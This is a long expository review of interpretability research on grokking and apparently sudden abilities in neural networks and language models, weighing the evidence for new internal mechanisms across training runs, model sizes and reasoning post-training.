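If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if they all count equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

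This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

### The same two ablations throughout training

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into progress measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the output, so this loss is low if those frequencies alone give the right answers. For the excluded loss, they deleted the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, so this loss is low if the network can answer those pairs without them.

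| Period | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

At epoch 1,400, the network could answer its training pairs without the waves, and the waves alone gave poor answers. By the end of training, both results had reversed, as expected if the mechanism had changed.

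A hypothetical network illustrates why accuracy can lag so far behind. Suppose one part of the network follows the rule and gives the right answer a lead of r over the alternatives. Another part memorizes, adding a lead of m to the right answer on training pairs but to some wrong answer on unseen pairs. Training gradually increases r and reduces m.

| r | m | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Answer on unseen pairs |
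|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 10.0 | Wrong |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 2.3 | 5.1 | Wrong |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.0 | Tied |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 2.3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | Right |
| 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Right |

The training loss stays constant, the two progress measures change steadily, and the answer on unseen pairs flips halfway through. However, the loss on unseen pairs falls from the start here, whereas in the real network it stayed flat for all 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. The real network therefore probably shifted from one part to the other more abruptly than in a steady exchange.

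So the network gradually built a new mechanism while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That mechanism took over the network's answers to those pairs late in training, and the takeover was faster than the building. Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as gradual amplification "rather than being a sudden shift", which fits the building of the mechanism better than the takeover.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" attributes both circuit formation and cleanup to weight decay. The wave circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than memorization does, so training keeps moving towards it. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, but the training and test losses still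 fell sharply, together, some way into training, so the delay and the sharpness must have at least partly separate causes.

Both progress measures edit the network's output, so they show which pattern the answers follow at each checkpoint but not which heads or neurons produce it. The five frequencies come from the finished network, so nobody can compute either measure until training ends. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when a network will generalize.

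### Why the rule replaces memorization

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why training abandons a solution that already fits every example. Weight decay favours circuits that produce large output scores from small weights, which the paper calls efficient. A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows, while a circuit that follows the rule can stay as it is. Above some critical dataset size, the rule-following circuit is more efficient. The network memorizes first because that is quicker to learn, then slowly shifts to the rule.

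This theory predicted two behaviors that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, it should return to memorizing and lose its accuracy on unseen examples, even though the smaller dataset contains nothing new. They observed this and called it ungrokking. Neither circuit should dominate near the critical size, and they found that networks trained there generalized late and reached only 83% accuracy, which they called semi-grokking.

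If accuracy had jumped only because a steadily improving network crossed a threshold in the metric, there would be no reason to expect it to fall when researchers removed training examples, or to settle at 83%. Ungrokking doesn't show how quickly the network changed internally, though, since a gradual decline can cross the same threshold.

Varma and colleagues also built a small model of the competition. Its output is a rule table multiplied by a strength g, plus a memorized table multiplied by a strength m. On training examples only the sum g + m matters, because both tables are right. If the tables use separate weights, weight decay charges an amount proportional to

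G²·g^(2/κ) + M²·m^(2/κ),

where G and M are the weight norms that each table needs at strength 1, and κ is roughly the number of layers that have to grow to strengthen the output.

With κ = 1, the mixture that reaches a given sum with the lowest penalty has g/m = M²/G². With κ = 3, splitting the sum incurs a higher penalty than drawing it all from one table, so the table with the lower penalty supplies all of it. If M²/G² rises from 0.9 to 1.1 as the dataset grows, the rule's share rises from 47% to 52% with κ = 1 and from 0% to 100% with κ = 3. Semi-grokking looks more like the κ = 1 case, at least in the run that reached 83%.

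The second case resembles a first-order phase transition, in which a system switches from one stable state to another. In 2024, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel described grokking in two-layer networks as such a transition. Any account of this kind assumes that the network is large enough for one state to dominate almost completely, and that training is long and noisy enough for the network to leave the state it reached first. The plateau would then resemble supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until something triggers freezing.

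### What a lead over generalization proves

Many studies of grokking report that some internal quantity changes before accuracy does, and treat this as a sign that the quantity causes grokking. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, withdrew such a claim. An earlier version of the paper called synchronization, the agreement of many hidden units on one frequency, a causal precursor of grokking. But the supporting experiment changed the weight decay after the units had synchronized and never manipulated synchronization itself.

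The new version covers 180 runs on nine tasks, of which 179 grokked. In every one of those 179 runs, the network memorized its training set before it generalized, and on average memorization led by more than synchronization did. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore have a lead, whether or not it has any connection with the rule. (The restricted loss is less open to this objection, since it stayed high while the network memorized.)

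When the units synchronized also barely predicted when a run would generalize, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 between the two times within a task. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between synchronization and generalization varied more from run to run than the time of generalization did, so knowing the synchronization time did not help forecast generalization.

The date of synchronization depends on how a researcher analyzes the network. Sivasankar averaged each hidden unit's activation over all inputs with the same answer, listed these averages in order of the answer, and looked for the unit's strongest frequency. Numerical order is the wrong order for multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list, so if a network uses waves to multiply, they will look regular in this order and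 scrambled in numerical order.

The table shows when the units synchronized relative to generalization, averaged over the runs in which they synchronized. Both columns use the same activations from the same networks.

| Modulus | Order given by powers | Ordinary order |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 steps before | 2,311 steps after |
| 97 | 1,237 steps before | 1,327 steps after |
| 113 | 405 steps before | 2,306 steps after |

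A researcher using the ordinary order would conclude that the structure usually formed after the network generalized. Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold, because even untrained networks score higher in the order given by powers. When Sivasankar required the same rise above the untrained level in both orders, the score in the order given by powers still reached it first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each modulus.

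Sivasankar measured only one layer, and in an earlier experiment on addition, removing that layer reduced accuracy by only 12 percentage points. The synchronized units may therefore have contributed little to the main computation.

### Compression that continues afterwards

Other measurements change too late to explain the jump. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) found that the effective rank of a network's embedding kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the network generalized. This rank is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors for the input tokens vary. By contrast, Yunis and colleagues had reported that the test loss falls at the same time as the network finds low-rank weights.

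A single measurement at the jump can therefore mislead. In one comparison, Truong held the overall size of the weights at slightly different levels in two groups of MLPs. When accuracy rose, the effective rank was about 46 in one group and 48 in the other. Much later, it was still about 42 in the first group, which never generalized fully, but had fallen to about 12 in the second.

The timing also depends on the architecture. A transformer had completed 87% of its compression by the time it generalized, but only 25% when LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations, was added. The fall in rank is thus a poor guide to when a network learned the rule, and any part of the fall that comes after generalization cannot have caused it. Truong also reports that in some MLPs the rank levelled off and then fell again, so even a long plateau may not be the final value.

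### A task with almost no visible progress

Nanda and colleagues found that a circuit formed gradually, but this may not happen in every network that groks. Lin and Wang adapted the restricted and excluded losses to one of their tasks, deciding whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both even or both odd. In a table of all the inputs, the correct answers form a checkerboard. They calculated the restricted loss using only the checkerboard pattern in the network's output.

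In four runs, each with a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs, the restricted loss stayed near the level of guessing until about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss began to fall. The checkerboard's share of the activity in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until the network generalized. Across 30 runs on this task, the size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting value during the plateau, whereas it fell steadily in the modular-addition network.

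These results are good evidence that the complete rule appeared abruptly in this task, but weaker evidence about whether its parts did. The checkerboard is the product of two stripe patterns, one for each number's parity, and a network could learn these first without any checkerboard appearing. Lin and Wang identify the frequencies of the two stripe patterns but report only the combined one. Something was certainly changing on the plateau, because the orderly response to weight decay described earlier began about 4,000 epochs before accuracy reached 90%.

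### Slow representations and a biased final layer

The late handover in modular addition raises the question of whether the network's internal representation was also late, or only the use it made of it. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separated the two by dividing networks into an encoder, which turns the input into a representation, and the final linear layer, which turns the representation into an answer. (They call the final layer the readout, but it is part of the network and not a researcher's measurement.)

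One test of the representation projects it onto random subspaces and finds the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear boundary can still separate the different answers at least half the time. A smaller number means a better-organized representation. The test was applied to modular addition, composition of permutations, and a task whose answer depends on three bits hidden among 40.

The number fell throughout training. Roughly 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples, and 5% to 50% of its fall on unseen ones, came before accuracy on unseen examples began to rise. This counts against a strict version of the "lazy-to-rich" account, in which a network first fits the data with nearly fixed features and then abruptly starts to learn new ones. But at the low end of the range for unseen examples, 95% of the improvement came during or after the jump in accuracy, so "gradual" is too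 strong a word for some of these networks.

The final layer behaved differently. Before the networks generalized, the representation pushed this layer's updates in a direction that suited training examples much better than unseen ones. This bias faded as the networks grokked, and it was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok. Chou and colleagues conclude that the final layer fits the training data before the representation can support the rule.

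They also examined a well-known case of grokking on images of handwritten digits, which came from unusually large starting weights and only 1,000 training examples. The representation got worse at first, and accuracy ended at about 80%, though a much simpler method can reach nearly 98%. The delay disappeared with ordinary training. They call this grokking spurious, which seems fair as a judgment of the training recipe. But the delay inside the network was still real, and changing the metric would not remove it.

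### The same reasoning path with and without grokking

A network can also generalize late by extending a mechanism it already has. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on invented facts and on questions that combine two of them, such as what year a certain person's wife was born. Answering requires finding the wife, then her birth year. The networks reused the same weights in successive layers, so later layers could look up the second fact the same way earlier layers had looked up the first.

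Training included all 40,000 facts but no combined questions about 2,000 of them. To trace the reasoning, He and colleagues translated the internal states at each layer into the names they most resembled and checked whether the intermediate answer (the wife, in this example) appeared. The network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the intermediate answer for the held-back facts, and by about a million steps the network reliably used that answer.

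When He and colleagues added training questions that paired the held-back facts with other facts, the long delay was no longer necessary. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer to the test questions passed through the right intermediate answer, as in the network that had grokked. They conclude that the reasoning path formed early and that grokking extended it to more facts.

This is evidence against a change of kind at the moment of the jump, but only for this task and this type of transformer. Finding the intermediate answer in a layer doesn't prove that later layers used it, and He and colleagues did not report removing it. They also call the two paths "identical", which is stronger than the evidence supports, since two networks can find the same intermediate answer by different computations.

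In another run, the researchers added questions that used the held-back facts only in the second step. The accuracy curve again looked like grokking, but the network reached the correct answers without going through the intermediate answer, and it was worse at combining newly learned facts with old ones. The same delayed jump in accuracy can therefore come from different mechanisms.

### Attempts to manipulate the cause

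Two groups of experiments tried to change the suspected cause directly. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured a network's spectral entropy, which is 1 if its representation varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies in only one. In all ten runs on modular addition, spectral entropy dropped before the network generalized, an average of 1,020 steps earlier.

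To keep the entropy high, they mixed each example's representation (90%) with that of another example (10%) during training. Generalization came about 5,000 steps later than the usual 14,360 (p = 0.044), and about 8,300 steps later when they also kept the size of the weights on its normal course.

The second result makes weight size an unlikely explanation, but the experiment did not isolate entropy. If the two mixed examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the covariance of the representations by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. That shrinks the variation equally in every direction and leaves the entropy unchanged. Mixing must therefore have affected the entropy indirectly, by changing what the network learned, and that change could have delayed generalization regardless of the entropy. Mixing also gave the final layer some information about the wrong sum. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they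 did not rule out side effects on the gradients and the optimizer. Low entropy is also not enough for generalization. In an MLP, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level at which the transformers generalized, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) manipulated a form of curvature. Xu measured it by taking one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeating the steps in the opposite order, and calculating the distance between the two endpoints. This distance reflects curvature because both orders would lead to the same weights if the slope of the loss were the same everywhere. The tasks were turning commands into actions and tracking the depth of nested brackets. In all 25 runs where Xu found both a rise in the distance and generalization, the rise came first. At the slowest learning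 rates, it came within the first 5% of the time to generalization, which again makes the lead weak evidence of a cause.

To suppress the effect, Xu removed or penalized the part of each gradient that lay outside the main directions of an ordinary run. This prevented grokking in modular arithmetic and delayed or prevented it in the other two tasks. But it also restricted every step to a small part of the weight space, which might block almost any new learning. None of Xu's five conditions confined training to random directions for comparison, so the experiment cannot distinguish the role of curvature from that of a general restriction on learning.

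Boosting the curvature had no effect in modular arithmetic. In the command task, networks with added noise generalized at about step 8,500, which Xu reports as a 32% speed-up. However, the fastest of the three ordinary runs needed 9,500 steps, and ordinary runs at the same learning rate in the paper's main experiment needed 6,500 to 7,200. The effect was clearer in the bracket task, where a single push cut the time to generalize from 2,900 steps to 1,500. Curvature, or something else the push changed, may therefore limit how quickly networks generalize in that task, but the experiments do not show that curvature is the general cause of grokking.

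### Rate, kind and phase in grokking

There is strong evidence that the network reorganizes internally when it groks modular addition. Its dependence on the waves reversed between the start and end of training, and the theory of two competing circuits correctly predicted that a network could ungrok. The same conclusion does not apply to everything researchers call grokking. In the two-step questions, the network seems to have applied an existing path to more facts, and in the digit task, it was probably recovering from a bad start.

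The rate of internal change differed between tasks. Of the modular-addition network's first 14,000 epochs, the new circuit took about 8,000 to form and cleanup took another 4,600. Even the fast part was fast mainly compared with the long plateau. In the odd-or-even task, the complete rule appeared almost as suddenly as the test loss improved, though its components may have formed earlier.

Evidence of a phase transition comes from varying the amount of data. The sharpening that Bi and colleagues found as the modulus grew is decent support for a phase transition in modular addition, and the critical dataset size in the efficiency theory is consistent with one. Neither establishes that the transition is first-order, or that a single network crosses a phase boundary when its accuracy jumps.

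## The tests applied to abilities of language models

Grokking happens within one training run, but most claims that language models gain abilities suddenly come from comparing finished models of different sizes, so several of the tests cannot be used.

### A jump across sizes is not a jump during training

Training doesn't turn a model with 1 billion weights into one with 10 billion, so researchers can't measure how far the weights moved or interpolate between the two models. An attention head from one usually won't fit into the other. Researchers can estimate the curvature and the learning coefficient of each model, but a larger network has more directions to add up, so a difference between the models is hard to interpret. Using the same random seed for both doesn't help. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* points out that one seed produces unrelated starting weights at different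 sizes.

Researchers can still compare mechanisms, by checking whether ablation and patching find the same kinds of component doing the same job in both models.

An ability can jump between model sizes even if it grows gradually during training. Suppose an ability takes 100,000 steps to grow to full strength, and starts growing at step 150,000 in a small model and at step 50,000 in a large one. If both runs stop at step 150,000, the small model has none of the ability and the large one has all of it, even though the growth took two-thirds of the large model's run. Conversely, if the ability appears within 100 steps in both models, at step 60,000 in one and step 40,000 in the other, both finished models have it, and a plot of the ability against model size is flat.

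### Two clusters of training runs

A jump in ability between model sizes can also be luck, because runs of the same size with different random seeds can fall into separate clusters, as described earlier. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. One cluster of runs mostly failed and the other mostly succeeded. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, except for one abrupt step between two and three layers.

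Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one network at each size will see a failure followed by a success 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6), which can look like a sudden new ability. The most common outcome also switches from failure to success, although the chance of success rose by only 30 percentage points.

Some minimum size does seem necessary. No one-layer network, however wide, could add the longer numbers, though these networks added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did.

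These clusters remained under a continuous metric, which is evidence against a pure metric artefact. However, the loss can't fall below zero, so if skill varies smoothly but widely enough across seeds, the networks that are confidently right all have losses near zero, which can look like a second cluster.

A second experiment probably avoids this problem. It started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news and questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 runs with different random weights fell into two clusters. The better cluster scored 25% or a little more, about the level of guessing, so its loss should have been well above zero. The two clusters remained when a continuous loss replaced accuracy, and a statistical test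 rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss formed one cluster, so the split did not merely separate runs that trained well overall from runs that trained badly.

This result is weak evidence about exam knowledge, though, because the networks in the lower cluster scored near 0% for failing to answer in the multiple-choice format. All 80 networks also inherited the same lower layers, so they probably started with much the same knowledge, and they can't substitute for 80 separate pretraining runs.

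The third experiment comes closest to showing a difference in kind. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both of two rules. One rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different questions for "The dog that can swim will bark." The first gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the second gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Most of the six-layer networks scored 100% on such sentences, and some scored 0%. A network that scores 0% has learned the second rule and applies it consistently.

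Two networks that follow different rules must compute something different, but the experiment doesn't show which parts of them differ, or whether networks in the two clusters share most of their circuitry. It also compares networks only after training, so it can't show whether any of them switched from one rule to the other during training, or how fast.

### A circuit for abstract patterns

The best-studied circuit for an apparently sudden ability in large models handles simple abstract patterns. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights two examples of a three-token pattern and asked it to complete a third. The patterns were ABA and ABB. In the ABA pattern, "dog lamp dog" and "pen fish pen" might be followed by "tree sock", which the model should complete with "tree".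 The researchers chose the tokens at random, so the model couldn't rely on words that usually occur together, and it got 95% right.

They found three kinds of attention head that work in sequence.

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark the last token of each example as an A or a B, depending on which earlier token it matches.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
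3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, look up which token in the unfinished example plays that role.

Yang and colleagues looked for the first two kinds by patching activations between prompts such as "dog lamp dog" and "lamp dog dog". Both end in "dog", but "dog" is the A of an ABA pattern in the first and the B of an ABB pattern in the second. If copying a head's output from one prompt into the other pushes the answer towards the source prompt's pattern, the head must carry more than the identity of the last token.

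They then removed heads in order of their patching scores, using new prompts. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to near zero. In the control, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to do as much damage. This comparison was rather easy to pass, however, because the control removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers. Randomly chosen heads would have been a fairer comparison. Each of the two experiments used only 20 prompts.

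Across all the heads in the model, scores for symbolic induction were almost unrelated to scores for ordinary induction (r = 0.13), so symbolic induction heads are not just ordinary induction heads that also work on patterns.

In an extended version of the study, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families and added two kinds of analogy problem. They found robust evidence for the three kinds of head in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but equivocal evidence in GPT-2. GPT-2 is older and smaller than most of the others and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. All 13 models had finished training, so the study provides good evidence of a mechanism but no evidence of how or when it formed.

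### More examples strengthen the same circuit

Smaller models can have this circuit and still do badly. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tracks it in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B as the number of examples in the prompt rises from one to ten, with the weights unchanged. Gemma completed 17% of ABA patterns correctly after one example, while its overall accuracy was 93% after four and 99% after ten.

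The strongest heads in Gemma stayed mostly the same as the number of examples increased. From each number of examples tested to the next, at least four of the five strongest symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five, and so did at least four of the five strongest retrieval heads. The effect of patching the strongest symbolic induction head grew about eightfold, from 0.9 to 7.4 in raw output scores. Llama behaved similarly. The ranking was much less stable in Qwen, where only one of the five strongest symbolic induction heads kept its place throughout.

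The next step was to copy activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with fewer. The table shows Gemma's accuracy on the ABA pattern.

| What came from the ten-example prompt | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 1% |
| Retrieval heads only | 67% | 18% |
| All kinds of head that could be patched | 88% | 56% |

The gain in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because patching only the retrieval heads, which carry the answer itself, accounts for 50 of the 71 points. In the second column, the prompt has no examples to show which pattern the researcher wants, so a score of 1% doesn't mean that the model lacks the ability. The score of 56% shows that the rest of the network can use a signal about the pattern as soon as it gets one. Patching random heads outside the circuit left accuracy below 1%.

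The control mentioned earlier, in which the donor prompt has the same pattern but different tokens, is stricter. In Llama, patching the symbolic induction heads after one example raised accuracy on ABA from 60% to 83% whether or not the tokens matched, so these heads seem to carry the pattern itself. In Gemma and Qwen, mismatched donors produced about 69% and 52% of the effect of matched ones, so the heads in those models probably also carry some information about particular tokens.

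These experiments varied the number of examples in the prompt, not training time, so they do not show how the circuit formed. They do suggest that an ability can appear to jump between model sizes without a new mechanism. If researchers had given every model only one example, the 2-billion-weight model would have looked nearly incapable and the 8-billion-weight model fairly capable, yet both contain the circuit. The models come from different families, so size may not be the only relevant difference between them. Still, anyone who reports a new ability in larger models should at least try longer prompts on the smaller ones.

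### A new mechanism after accuracy has levelled off

Researchers need checkpoints from training to see how the circuit forms. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch on the same two patterns and tested every saved checkpoint. Most used the GPT-2 small architecture, with about 86 million weights.

The main test tries to switch the network from one pattern to the other by changing its activations. It averages the activations at the last token of the example, once over many ABA prompts and once over many ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, it subtracts the ABA average and adds the ABB average at that position. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer that fits the other pattern. A high flip rate means that the network represents the pattern the same way whatever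 the tokens are, and uses that representation to choose its answer.

| Weights | Different tokens | Patterns | Flip rate when accuracy reached 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 86 million | 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 86 million | 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 86 million | 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |
| 0.5 million | 50 | 2 | 96% |

With 50 tokens, the larger network solved the task without using a common representation of the pattern, or at least not one that the swap could reach. Its flip rate rose sharply only after about 6.5 times as many steps. Accuracy was already near its maximum, so it hardly changed while the mechanism did, which is the reverse of a jump created by a metric.

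The number of tokens may matter because it determines how many examples are possible. With 50 tokens there are only 4,900 (50 × 49 × 2), few enough for a large network to memorize which pattern each one follows. With 10,000 tokens there are about 200 million. The smallest network may not have had room for so many separate cases, which would explain why it went straight to the common representation. Li and Webb give a similar explanation, although they describe the early solution as statistical and did not determine how it works.

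This is good evidence of a change in kind, but it is incomplete because Li and Webb did not know which parts of the network carried the early solution, so they could not ablate those parts to check that the network had abandoned it. The evidence about speed is weaker because the flip rate is itself a thresholded metric. It counts only complete switches from one answer to the other, so the common representation may have strengthened gradually before it could change any answers.

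The flip rate is also weak evidence of which parts of a network are involved, since two networks can have the same rate and carry out the computation differently. Li and Webb trained a network with no attention, and its flip rate also reached 100%. Their transformers had symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds of head in Llama's circuit. These transformers instead applied the pattern by gradually rotating the internal state at the last position. So the experiment doesn't show how the full circuit formed in Llama.

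The Pythia experiment on the head that learned to suppress a repeated name is the clearest comparison across public checkpoints described so far for models trained on ordinary text.

### Does reasoning training create new mechanisms?

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant or a reasoning model. Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, often reconsidering along the way with a word such as "wait". Because the post-trained model starts from the base model's weights, researchers can exchange parts and activations between the two.

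Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this habit of reconsidering. They compared Llama 3.1-8B with a version trained to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. They ran both models on the same written solutions and averaged each model's activations from shortly before the moments of reconsideration. They then subtracted the overall average to get a direction for each model.

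Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The reasoning model's own direction had about the same effect. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. The base model therefore already represented something that precedes reconsideration, and the network learned to use it during post-training.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, whereas random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. This is less surprising because both models came from the same weights. The steering results are stronger evidence. Adding other directions, such as one for ordinary deduction, had much less effect, and the base model's direction did not work by directly raising the score of "wait". But random noise also made the reasoning model reconsider somewhat more often, and the direction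 was active in many places where no reconsideration followed. Ward and colleagues conclude that they found only one part of the mechanism, in one model.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of the improvement a base model could produce with help. They sorted the sentences written by a reasoning model into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. The base model then solved problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations selected a category, and that category's vector steered the base model.

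Three of the nine pairs started from a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, which makes them easy to compare. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Post-training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
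| Distillation-like training, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The four distilled models averaged about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for this group, but that figure includes the model with mixed training. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new ones.

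The controls support the first half of this claim. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the categories at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without help. So the benefit doesn't come merely from disturbing the model at the right moments.

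The share of the gap that steering closed varied a good deal, though. On the two harder benchmarks, it was only 49% to 60% for the models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The rest of the gap could come from new mechanisms or from a shortcoming of the vectors. The base model also had a lot of help, since the reasoning model flagged each disagreement and the vectors were fitted to the reasoning model's choices.

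The second half of the conclusion is less certain. Steering affected 5% to 12% of tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 12% to 24% for the distilled ones. The distilled models thus differ from their base models on more tokens, and a larger change should be harder to reproduce with a dozen vectors, whether or not it involves new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that limitations of their vectors could explain the low recovery.

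The pair that Ward and colleagues studied is among the nine, and steering closed essentially none of its gap. This fits their finding that steering never made the base model begin to reconsider. The base model shared a representation with the reasoning model, but that was not enough to make it reason the same way.

### Moments of insight

DeepSeek's developers highlighted passages in which a model seems to realize its mistake halfway through a solution. The weights stay fixed while the model writes, so such a moment is not a transition in training. But the ability to write such passages could appear suddenly during training.

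d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested this on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They trained three models by reinforcement learning, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and collected over a million solutions from checkpoints 50 steps apart. Another language model judged whether each solution changed strategy partway through. To count as a real moment of insight, a change of strategy had to help on a problem that every earlier checkpoint had usually failed, and such changes had to be rare at the earlier checkpoints.

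About 6.3% of solutions changed strategy. These changes did not become more common with training, usually coincided with lower accuracy, and almost never met the full definition. Models are more likely to change strategy on problems that are difficult for them, so the lower accuracy doesn't prove that the changes do harm. Reconsidering can help, since prompting a model to do so when it was uncertain raised its accuracy in mathematics by 8.4 percentage points.

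The training runs were a fairly undemanding test because the models barely improved, so there was no sudden improvement for insight to explain. The smallest model went from 31% to 35% in mathematics and from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords, and it still solved almost none of the puzzles. The results are good evidence against taking the word "wait" as a sign of a new ability, but they come entirely from written solutions and don't show what happened inside the models.

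### Information that the answer does not use

Post-training can also change how well a model's answers reflect what it represents. *Represented but misread* compares six base models with their post-trained versions on two judgments, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text and whether a statement containing a negation is true.

Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations distinguished human texts from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not and were often worse than chance. Post-training lowered d′, a standard measure of sensitivity, by an average of 0.34. For a model that starts at chance, this would reduce the probability that it rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text from 50% to about 41%.

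With negated statements, the classifiers could identify the true ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models didn't use this information in their answers, but their post-trained versions did.

A classifier can find information that the network never uses, as in the experiments on carrying digits, so swapping parts between checkpoints is more informative. Two models had checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and their answers about authorship changed during the stage in which the models imitate example dialogues. One experiment joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. Another copied internal states between checkpoints. From the middle layers on, copying the states at the question, which came after the text, transferred the change, but copying the states at the text did not. These results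 are compatible because the early layers process the question as well as the text.

From the middle layers on, the improvement on negated statements again came from the states after the statement. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. So post-training mainly changed how the models used information they already had, though it also changed the information somewhat. The exchanges compare whole stages of training, so they can't show whether the change was sudden.

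### How strong the evidence is in each case

The table sorts these abilities, and two from earlier sections, by what researchers have found inside the networks. None of the cases of a new mechanism comes from comparing models of different sizes, and the examples are far from representative. Berti and colleagues note that researchers have not tested most of the 137 emergent abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues for an internal mechanism.

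| Evidence | Ability | What researchers compared | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mechanism, good evidence | Predicting repeated text with induction heads | Checkpoints and altered training runs | Weaker evidence in large models |
| | Choosing the right name in a sentence | Checkpoints | Speed depends on the measurement |
| | Completing patterns in small networks with few tokens | Checkpoints | Earlier mechanism unknown |
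| Existing mechanism strengthened or newly used | Completing patterns after more examples | Prompts of different lengths | No change in the weights |
| | Mathematics after reinforcement learning | Base and reasoning models | About half the gap remains on harder problems for larger models |
| | Reconsidering a solution | Base and reasoning models | One model, and only part of the mechanism |
| | Judging negated statements | Base and post-trained models | Representation also changed somewhat |
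| Mechanism found, origin unknown | Completing patterns in large models | Finished models | No checkpoints |
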